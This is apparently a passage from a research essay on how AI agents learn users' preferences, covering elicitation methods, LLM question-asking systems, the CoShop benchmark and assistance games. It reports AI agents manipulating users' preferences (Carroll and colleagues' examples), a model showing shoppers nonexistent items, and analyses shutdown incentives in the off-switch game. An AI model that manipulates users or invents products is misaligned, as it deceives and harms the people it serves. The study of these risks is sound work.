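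A follow-up question is usually worth much less. If its answer is also right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the first answer, the agent gains only 0.16 by asking it. The agent keeps its choice of hotel if the two answers agree and goes back to booking the suburban hotel if they conflict.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent already believes. If past trips suggest a 90% chance that the user wants rest, the agent should book the country inn. An 80% reliable answer of "nightlife" would only lower that chance to 69%. The country inn would still be best, so the agent has no reason to ask.

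Many systems use a simpler measure, expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty about the user. This measure doesn't account for what the agent will do with the answer. If the suburban hotel were worth 10 to both kinds of user, the question would still yield as much information, but it would be worth nothing. *VISTA* (2026), a method for learning people's values from survey answers, partly addresses this. It picks the questions that are most informative about the answers it has to predict, and stops when the value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the best question's value at the start.

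One answer can also help the agent guess others. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user with n yes-or-no preferences. The agent asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does. If the preferences are unrelated, asking never raises expected utility, since even a blind guess is right half the time. Asking can raise it only when one answer improves several guesses. For example, the answer to "Are you travelling with a baby?" helps the agent guess the user's preferences for the room, the flight time and the restaurant.

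### Minimax regret

The rule above needs a probability for each kind of user. Minimax regret, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed for preference elicitation in the 2000s, needs only a list of the utility functions that fit the answers so far. "Regret" here is another name for utility loss. For each option, the agent works out the largest loss that any function on the list would imply, and it picks the option for which this is smallest:

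choose x to minimise the maximum, over all u on the list, of [u(best option for u) − u(x)]

In the hotel example, the user could lose 7 units of utility at the country inn (if they want nightlife) or the downtown hotel (if they want rest), and would lose 3 at the suburban hotel in either case. The agent books the suburban hotel because its worst-case loss is smallest. If the agent can ask questions first, it looks for one that will reduce the worst-case loss, and it stops asking when that loss is small enough to accept. This guarantees a limit on the user's loss, which minimizing the average loss would not do.

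The guarantee can lead to a worse result on average. If there is a 90% chance that the user wants rest, minimax regret still recommends the suburban hotel, worth 6.9 on average, over the country inn, worth 9.2. The basic method also can't use an answer that is right 80% of the time, because such an answer rules out neither kind of user and the worst-case loss stays at 3. The agent can treat the answer as certain, but then the guarantee fails whenever the user makes a mistake. Minimax regret suits an agent that knows almost nothing about how common different preferences are but can rely on the answers it gets.

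### Forty questions about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used adaptive comparisons to find out what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. In the transplant authorities' own exercise, participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which is more important if all else is equal. They are given no amounts, so the exercise is open to the same problem as swing weights that ignore the range. In the study, people instead compared options that each listed six results for the whole system. In one comparison, the second option raised the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%, but lowered the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%.

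They assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the six. They justify this partly by a proof that without some such restriction, finding the best outcome even for two people together can take a number of yes-or-no answers that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Their algorithm has two phases:

1. Each answer rules out some weights. If a person prefers x to y, the weights must give x at least as high a score as y. The algorithm picks comparisons that cut through the middle of the remaining set of weights, for up to 30 questions.
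2. If the weights are still not precise enough, the algorithm covers the space of possible outcomes with millions of candidates. These are scaled so that a person's favourite is the one whose levels are in proportion to their weights, and finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights. The algorithm asks the person to rank a small random sample through comparisons, uses the ranking to eliminate candidates that can't be the favourite, and repeats until one is left.

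The first phase is fast but may stall before it reaches the desired precision, while the second has a proven limit on the expected number of questions. In simulations, the combination needed fewer questions than either phase alone or minimax regret. The comparison is a little unfair to minimax regret, which is usually used to find a good option, not to determine every weight precisely. A recent algorithm by Ge and colleagues needed about as few questions as the combination, but its error was larger when the simulated answers contained mistakes.

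Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the real survey. They answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), then ten more to test the fitted weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. The figure rose to 93.6% when Zilberstein and colleagues also counted a prediction as correct if the option the person chose scored no more than 0.1 below the other.

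That margin is generous. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1. On average, people gave a weight of 0.04 to transport distance and 0.09 to the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities. Moving either from its worst level to its best would change the score by less than the margin, so getting such a trade-off backwards would hardly affect a model's test result. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. The results therefore come from people willing to answer about 50 difficult questions. Few users would do that for a hotel booking, though some might for a pension.

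Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models. The best model predicted 73.1% of the test answers, compared with 82.3% for the fitted weights alone. When the models also received the weights, the best score rose to 79.2%. This is only about four fewer correct answers out of 130 than the weights alone, so the models with the weights may not be worse. But adding the explanations didn't improve on the weights' predictions.

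They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average of the participants' utility functions. In a simulation with historical data, this policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simpler rule, which gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years, achieved 92%. That rule provides most of the improvement over current policy without asking each participant 40 questions, although it was the survey that showed people cared most about years gained.

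### Language models that ask the questions

The classical procedures need someone to list the attributes and write the questions, but a language model can do both during a conversation. Belinda Li and colleagues proposed this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and called it generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model asks the user open-ended questions and uses the conversation to make later decisions for them. Li and colleagues aimed to draw out details that users wouldn't think to put in a prompt.

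GATE lets the language model choose the questions. Kunal Handa and colleagues added an explicit calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024). Their system, OPEN, uses a language model to propose features that might matter and to word the questions, but a separate program tracks the probable weight of each feature and picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

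Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, removed the need for a fixed list of features. Their method has the model write down many guesses about the user, discard those that conflict with earlier answers, and propose several multiple-choice questions. For each question, it then calculates

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | guess)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain. The first term is high if the agent can't predict the answer. The second is high if the answer would be unpredictable even for someone who knew the truth about the user. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the model has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century:

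| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the man were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A method that used only the first column would rate the last question almost as highly as the third. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by asking about details when the user would answer more or less at random.

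In games of 20 Questions, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over models that chose their own questions. GPT-4o's success rate at guessing animals, for example, rose from 45% to 93%. Without the step that discards inconsistent guesses, it fell to 25%, because the model's candidates still included animals that earlier answers had ruled out.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested the method on film tastes, with 200 simulated users and five questions each. It led to better-rated recommendations than the model's own questions did, but the advantage was smaller than in the game. A delegated agent can probably expect something closer to this smaller advantage, because tastes are less clear-cut than whether an animal has feathers. Someone who likes slow films may not like all of them. Language models played the users and rated the films, so the test doesn't show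 how people would respond.

The calculation is slow because it calls the model many times for each question. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to ask informative questions directly, using information gain as part of the reward. This training more than doubled a small model's success rate at 20 Questions. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four settings and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run. Some of the skill carried over to medical cases not included in training, but the paper does not test it on users' preferences.

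### An investment adviser with an explicit model of its client

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most developed of these systems for a delegated agent, one that recommends investment portfolios. The system keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability, and every answer raises the probabilities of the sets that fit it. It may ask the client to compare two portfolios, to say which of two goals matters more, or to confirm a rule such as a limit on volatility. A language model also converts free text, such as "I love volatility", into evidence about the weights. The system scores all the possible questions by expected information gain, with some corrections, and the language model puts only the highest-scoring one into words.

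GUIDE needs a first guess about the client before the conversation starts. Arcanjo and colleagues got theirs from a language model's general knowledge, whereas GUIDE uses rules that a program extracts from a US survey of investors, such as "crypto owners tend toward high risk tolerance". A developer can read, edit or delete each rule before it affects anyone.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five invented investors, including an aggressive young one and a conservative retiree. Each had a hidden utility function, and there were 75 portfolios to choose from. The table gives the average utility loss over 50 simulations of each investor.

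| System | After one question | After five questions |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 |
| OPEN | 0.678 | more than ten times GUIDE's |
| PEBOL, another earlier system | 0.651 | more than ten times GUIDE's |

A version of GUIDE that could only ask for comparisons between portfolios did equally well after one question, at 0.279. Versions without the survey data or the search for relevant goals started above 0.44. The early advantage therefore came mostly from the survey data and the goal search, while varying the type of question helped over the next few questions. After that, variety could do harm. For two of the investors, the full system's recommendations worsened after a good start, while the comparison-only version kept improving and ended up better.

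These results probably overstate GUIDE's lead over the earlier systems. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The gap was narrower when Claude Opus 4.7 asked its own questions without GUIDE. GUIDE reached its lowest loss sooner than the plain language models for two investors and was competitive for the other three. The hidden utility functions were also weighted sums, the form GUIDE assumes, and a language model answered for the investors. Tiwari and colleagues say tests with people should come next.

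### When the agent should stop asking

GUIDE stops asking questions when its ranking of the portfolios stabilizes. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent stops when no question is valuable enough to outweigh a fixed penalty for asking it. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, generates the possible answers to each question, and re-estimates the probabilities for each answer. The agent then calculates each question's value with the formula from the hotel example.

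In 18 of 20 conditions, the method matched or beat the best version of simpler rules, such as asking a set number of questions or continuing until the model's stated confidence reaches 90%. Those rules had the advantage of tuning for each task and cost, which a real agent usually can't do. The tasks included choosing flights for a user with known past choices and shopping from requests with missing details. The method also asked more questions when the stakes were higher, as when a correct medical diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal.

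It did worse when questions were expensive. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined animals and diagnoses, the results were as follows:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

An agent with accurate probabilities would not do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden on the user. The negative score in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that its stated probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. Their figure for the burden is also a guess, and they use the same one for every question, although a tenth question probably annoys a user more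 than the first and some questions are more personal than others.

### Proxies that answer for bidders

In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles of items, which helps when the items are worth more together. Ten items make 1,023 possible bundles, too many for a person to value one by one, but the auctioneer needs only enough information to decide who gets what. The user in the earlier example values a concert ticket and a train ticket at $200 together and nothing separately. If the only other bidder offers $90 for the concert ticket and $40 for the train ticket, and the user has already said that one ticket alone is useless, the auctioneer only needs to ask whether the pair is worth more than $130 to the user.

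A proxy is a program that answers the auction's questions for the bidder when it can and passes the rest on to the bidder. Zilberstein and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who use language models as proxies so that bidders have fewer questions to answer. A bidder could explain once that the tickets are for the same evening, and the proxy could work out that one is useless without the other.

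This saves effort only if the proxy's answers are good, and Ford and colleagues found that language models often give contradictory answers on a user's behalf. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. One question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other gave the prices of two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose the user would pay at most $300 for one room and $240 for another, and the rooms cost $200 and $180. The first room leaves the user $100 better off and the second $60, so the model should answer that the second room would have to be $40 cheaper.

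Ford and colleagues repeated each of 300 questions 15 times per model to average out random variation, then looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the answers. No set of values fitted any model's answers across the whole test. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design. Each model clearly favoured opposite options under the two ways of asking in one to six of 48 comparisons. A proxy with this problem could win a different bundle depending on how the auctioneer phrased the question.

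People also contradict themselves, but Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the bidders they would replace. Until someone makes that comparison, a proxy could check with the bidder whenever its two answers differ on which option is better.

### Attributes that are missing from the model

All these methods assume that the agent already knows which attributes matter and that the user can answer its questions. If the agent's model leaves out refundability, it treats every user as indifferent to refunds, so the calculated value of asking about them is zero. The agent will stop asking at what seems to be the right time and still buy the wrong ticket. GUIDE can add a new attribute during the conversation, but only one it can construct from its data about each portfolio.

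An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might reveal a missing attribute. But BED-LLM and the method of Dong and colleagues allow only questions with a fixed set of answers, because they have to calculate what each answer would change. A developer could have the agent ask the open question once before it buys anything expensive, regardless of the formula's result.

The assumption that the user can answer is harder to work around. In the hotel example, the user wants either rest or nightlife and reports it correctly 80% of the time, so the calculation doesn't cover a user who hasn't decided.

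## Preferences the user has not yet formed

A user who hasn't decided between rest and nightlife can still answer the agent's question. They may say "rest" because that option came first or because they are tired that afternoon. The agent would then raise its probability that they want rest, although they had not yet formed a preference. Many psychologists think people often form a preference when asked for one. If so, a utility function fitted to a user's answers partly reflects how the agent asked.

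### Two ways of asking, two rankings

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

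The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers had come from one utility function, they would have asked more for the bets they had picked. But they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time when they had picked the safe bet, and more for the safe bet only 6% of the time when they had picked the long shot.

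Students who reversed had rated their preferences as just as strong as those who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Imaginary stakes don't explain them either, because when 14 students played for real money after long and careful instructions, the two rates were 56% and 11%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

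One explanation is that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. On average, the students asked $3.56 more for a long shot than it would pay out. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the amount they could win influences them less.

The students may have had a preference that the pricing question measured badly, but this only partly explains the reversals. The overpricing disappeared when other students named the most they would pay to play, yet those students still reversed about half the time after picking the safe bet. The amount a bet could lose affected their choices but hardly affected their prices, and the opposite was true of the amount it could win. It is hard to say which answer, the choice or the price, was accurate.

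An interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed shows how firmly someone can hold conflicting answers. A student had picked a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet, and bought the safe bet back for 401. He was 149 points down and could see that she could do it again. To be consistent, he would have had to price the long shot below 400 or choose to play it, and neither felt right to him. An agent acting for this student would get him the long shot if it asked for prices and the safe bet if it asked for choices.

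### Articulated and basic values

In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two opposite views of how people answer questions about what they want. In the first, people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they want on almost any subject and an interviewer only has to ask clearly. In the second, people have only basic values, such as wanting to be safe or to treat others fairly. They have settled answers to familiar questions, but must work out the rest from their basic values when someone asks.

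Most people probably have a preference about how they take their coffee, but few have one about how much of their pension to hold in foreign shares. They know that they want a comfortable old age and dislike large losses, but neither implies a percentage. If an agent treats the first figure they give as settled, it will follow a number that a differently worded question might have changed. An agent can also waste a user's time by treating a settled preference as unformed, for example by explaining the merits of oat milk to someone who has ordered the same coffee for ten years.

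### What a user needs before they can answer

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, sort the features of a product by what a user needs in order to form a preference about them. The three types come from information economics:

- Search features, such as price and size, need only a question.
- Experience features need examples. A shopper may not know how they feel about sequins until they see some.
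- Credence features need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, two similar fabrics, before someone tells them the difference.

For example, someone buying their first hiking boots can state a size and a budget, but they may not know that tread depth affects which terrain they can safely walk on. In that case, asking them what depth they want is useless.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The agent asked about ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. For each one, participants could answer, say they didn't care, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44% asked for both. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

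The type of every feature except gender (men's or women's sweaters) also varied from person to person, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to explain.

These percentages show that people could answer after getting help, but not that they had formed a lasting preference. Any written answer counted, and nobody asked the participants again later. The study also had no comparison group that got the same question twice without the examples, so some participants might have written something the second time anyway.

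### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test of whether AI agents give users this kind of help. It has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: clothes from H&M, films and books. Each user has a target item, which is something that a real customer bought or rated highly. At the start, the user knows their preferences on only two to four features on average, although the target has about 37 relevant features for clothes and 88 for films and books. A test has four stages:

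1. Conversation: the agent talks with the user for up to five turns. It can ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items. The user forms a preference about a feature only if the agent mentions it in a suitable way, such as by explaining a credence feature.
2. Search: the agent looks through the catalogue more thoroughly and can retrieve up to 250 items.
3. Report: the agent describes its five best finds.
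4. Selection: the user picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed so far.

The agent succeeds if the user picks the target. It can therefore fail even when its report includes the right item, if the user hasn't learned enough to recognise it. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% |
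| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% |

No model scored above 56% in any catalogue when it had to talk to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6% under this condition, but 94.3% when it received a full description of the user's preferences at the start, so its ability to search was not the problem.

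Part of the drop comes from the number of features rather than their type. When Saracay and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with users who could answer any question, it averaged only 57%. Adding features that needed examples or explanations lowered the average to 27.7%.

None of the models volunteered explanations, although their instructions summarised the three types of feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said. In 47% of conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed users items that didn't exist. When the models showed real items, they often described only the features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%.

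Giving the models each user's past ratings did not help. GPT-4.1 mini's average was 24% with the ratings, lower than without them.

Companies have released stronger models since, and a model that volunteers explanations could do much better. The low scores also reflect some quirks of the benchmark. It infers the type of each feature from how often the customer bought items with it, so in the benchmark no clothes shopper can say whether they want something waterproof until they see an example, and no reader can name an author they want without an explanation. It also treats every feature of the target as something the user wants, though a customer may have bought a sweater in spite of its collar. The language model that decides which features an agent has asked about was right for only 74% of questions, so agents sometimes got no credit for a good question.

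A more basic limit is that CoShop fixes each user's target before the conversation starts, so the agent cannot make the user want a different item. CoShop therefore tests the discovery of existing preferences more than the construction of new ones. Real shoppers might come to like any of several boots, depending on which ones they saw first.

### Helping a user decide can become steering

If preferences depend on what the agent shows and explains, the agent can satisfy a user either by finding better boots or by making the user want the boots it has already found. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits,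 which would leave Alice truly satisfied but eating badly.

Carroll and colleagues model this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind. If aₜ is what the agent does on day t, its total score is

total = R_θ(a₁) + R_θ(a₂) + … + R_θ(aₙ)

Here θ is the state of mind used to judge the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, θ never changes. If the agent's actions can change it, someone has to decide which θ to use for each day.

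In one of their cases, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, a nudge is worth −100 to her and being left alone is worth 10. When she is energised, a nudge is worth 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. Suppose that she starts out tired and the trainer plans for three days:

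| Who judges | Nudge every day | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | −300 | 30 |
| Diana when energised | 300 | −300 |
| Diana as she is on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Her earlier and later preferences give opposite verdicts. The last two rows favour nudging, but only because the nudges change who does the judging.

Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Diana and for Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Most people would side with the original Bob, even if they are tempted to side with the energised Diana. No formula that uses only the numbers can favour the later preference for Diana and the earlier one for Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the reward functions must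 be missing something, such as how Bob came to his new beliefs, but doubt that anyone could draw out everything relevant from real users.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for the agent and finds a flaw in each. For example, an agent that always serves the user's original preference can still have a reason to influence the user. In one case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An agent that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to loathe it.

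Making the agent plan less far ahead sometimes keeps it from influencing the user. Over two days, nudging Diana scores 0 by her preferences on each day, and leaving her alone scores 20, so the trainer leaves her alone. But short-term planning creates other incentives to influence people. For example, a system that ignores later effects has reason to show clickbait, because it attracts attention immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

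The most cautious objective lets the agent act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as if the agent had done nothing. This rules out every nudge for Diana, but it is less restrictive for shopping. Telling a user that boots come in different widths would probably be allowed, since a user who knows this is glad to know it and one who doesn't would hardly mind hearing it. Showing someone expensive boots until they lose interest in cheap ones would not be allowed.

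These are toy cases with invented numbers, and they assume we can compare 100 points for one Diana with 100 points for the other. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

### The case for norms instead of utility functions

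In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences and the utility functions that represent them are the wrong target for an AI system. One of their reasons is that preferences derive from underlying motives. A utility function can record that a traveller prefers small hotels, but not whether they like quiet or want to support family businesses. The agent needs to know which it is to judge whether a large, quiet hotel would suit them.

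A second argument is that people can't always put their values on one scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they risk poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Their preferences may be incomplete, and a single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences. An agent that ranks the two countries anyway could push the person towards one before they have made up their mind.

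Defenders of utility functions often reply that anyone without one can be exploited, as the student with the two bets was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that incomplete preferences differ from contradictory ones. Suppose a traveller can't compare a nonstop flight with a one-stop. They might swap the nonstop for the one-stop, then pay a $10 fee to swap back, which leaves them with the original flight and $10 less. They can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The nonstop with the fee is worse than the nonstop without it, so they refuse the second swap without having to decide which flight is better.

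Change is the third problem. If Diana's preferences depend on what the trainer does, "satisfy Diana's preferences" doesn't tell the trainer what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow the norms for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant

- doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another;
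- helps with hard choices by informing the user, without pretending to know which option is best;
- lets the user's values change through reflection and experience, but doesn't manipulate them;
- respects other people's values too, and may refuse to help harm them.

Roles could distinguish a personal trainer who nudges a tired client to exercise from a news service that turns its readers into conspiracy theorists, which the numbers could not do. People hire a trainer to push them when they are tired, so the nudge fits the role, at least until the client tells the trainer to stop. People don't expect a news service to make them conspiracy theorists, so that influence doesn't fit its role.

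Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models this way, even if they describe it differently. The people who rate a model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. But the proposal is an untested research agenda, and people may disagree about what a role requires, as a shopkeeper and a customer might about what makes a good shopping assistant.

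### Why norms don't remove the trade-offs

An assistant booking a hotel can follow all these norms, including "respect the user's values", and still not know whether a better guest rating is worth another $20 a night to the user. It needs to know how the user weighs ratings against money, which is what a utility function records.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely grant this. They write that people buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single score can be appropriate for an agent with a narrow task. They also say that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help. So the two sides are closer on everyday purchases than they seem. The utility function can rank the hotels, and the norms can govern how the agent learns that function and when it should leave the choice to the user.

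Norms also conflict. A user can't make an informed choice of boots without some explanation, but an agent that explains every feature will exhaust their patience. If it explains the tread but not the stiffness of the sole, it has judged that the stiffness isn't worth the user's time. Carroll and colleagues point out that a reward function can encode any behaviour, including following norms, as long as it can depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the user asked the agent to stop.

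This weakens the claim that utility functions are inadequate, but it doesn't answer the main objection. A function that encodes good conduct would score the agent's behaviour, while those in most methods so far score what the user gets. Someone would still have to decide what counts as good conduct, and the user's choices alone aren't enough to determine that.

An agent can't stay entirely neutral either, because even when it leaves the choice to an undecided user, it has to show one hotel first. It can at least ask in two ways to check whether the user has decided. If they pick the quiet hotel but would pay more for the lively one, the agent can point out the conflict and give them time to think before booking anything. When Lichtenstein showed the student his conflicting answers, the student said he would need a lot more time.

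## Keeping the utility function uncertain and open to correction

An agent that questions its user can keep a probability for each utility function the user might have. It can keep updating these probabilities for as long as it works for the user, using instructions, purchases, returns and complaints as evidence. The agent still tries to maximise the user's utility but never treats its current estimate of that utility as final.

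### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a person and a machine, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- The user and the agent both see the state of the world, and both can act to change it.
- A parameter θ describes what the user wants. The user knows θ and the agent doesn't.
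- Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, on what each of them does, and on θ.
- Both know how likely each value of θ was at the start.

The shared reward separates this game from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person rather than to want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the agent a reason to learn and the user a reason to teach, although neither learning nor teaching is itself a goal of the game.

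In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The user makes two items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A user working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. An agent that assumes the user is working alone would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the user makes one of each, worth 1, the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The user loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the agent's items. In the best joint strategy, the user makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

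Users who understand how an agent learns may make some choices in order to teach it. A shopper might reject a tolerable suggestion to show the agent where the limit is. An agent that assumes every choice simply reflects taste will misunderstand these users.

### Reading a written formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to a function that someone has written down. The author of a function has certain situations in mind and tries to make it work in those. The function is therefore good evidence about what the author wants in those situations and weak evidence about anything else. In symbols,

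P(author writes ũ, given true utility u) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, judged by u, of what an agent optimising ũ would do in the situations the author had in mind, and β measures how good the author is at writing such functions. The agent combines this likelihood with its prior belief about u using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a traveller writes a formula for scoring flights and leaves out refundability. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the traveller would pay $60 extra for a refundable ticket and a 50% chance that they don't care about refunds. If every ticket the traveller had in mind was refundable, adding a penalty for non-refundable tickets would not have changed the booking. The agent therefore learns nothing from the omission, and its estimate stays at 50%.

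Now suppose the traveller was looking at two flights that were identical except that one was nonrefundable and $30 cheaper. Without the penalty, the agent would book the cheaper flight, which is $30 better for a traveller who doesn't care about refunds and $30 worse for one who does. If β is 0.05 per dollar and the only choices are the formulas with and without the penalty, a traveller who doesn't care leaves it out 82% of the time, and one who does leaves it out 18% of the time. Leaving it out now lowers the chance that the traveller cares from 50% to 18%.

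Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot. Its designer wrote a reward for maps with grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that treated the reward as evidence reliably avoided the lava in the simplest tests, where it could recognise each terrain. It did worse when it had to rely on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains.

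The robot avoided the lava because it judged each part of a route by the least favourable of the plausible utility functions. Uncertainty alone would not have been enough, because a robot that maximises average reward over the possible functions behaves as if it had one fixed function, their mean. But planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises. A shopping agent with the same rule would never book an unfamiliar kind of hotel that the user might love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better.

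### When to act and when to check

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the simplest such question, which is whether to go ahead. The agent can act at once, propose the action and wait for approval, or do nothing. Suppose a purchase is worth 10 to the user if they want it and −20 if they don't:

| Agent's confidence that the user wants it | Buy without asking | Do nothing | Check first, before the cost of asking |
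|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 |

If the agent is 60% confident that the user wants the purchase, buying is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it checks first and the user answers correctly, the purchase goes through only when they want it, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. At 90% confidence, checking is better than buying by only 2. If an interruption lowers the user's utility by 3, the agent should do nothing below 30%, ask between 30% and 85%, and buy without asking above 85%.

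This is the value of a question, as in the earlier hotel example, but the question is now "Shall I buy this?" Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user always answers correctly and asking has no downside, checking is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Such an agent has no reason to stop its user from switching it off, because the user would do so only when that was better.

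The answer changes if the user can return an unwanted item, so that a mistake lowers utility by, say, 2 instead of 20. At 60% confidence, buying is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, more than the 3 that checking is worth after subtracting the disutility of the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accounts for this possibility by weighing asking now against acting and learning from a correction.

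### How the user's mistakes change the calculation

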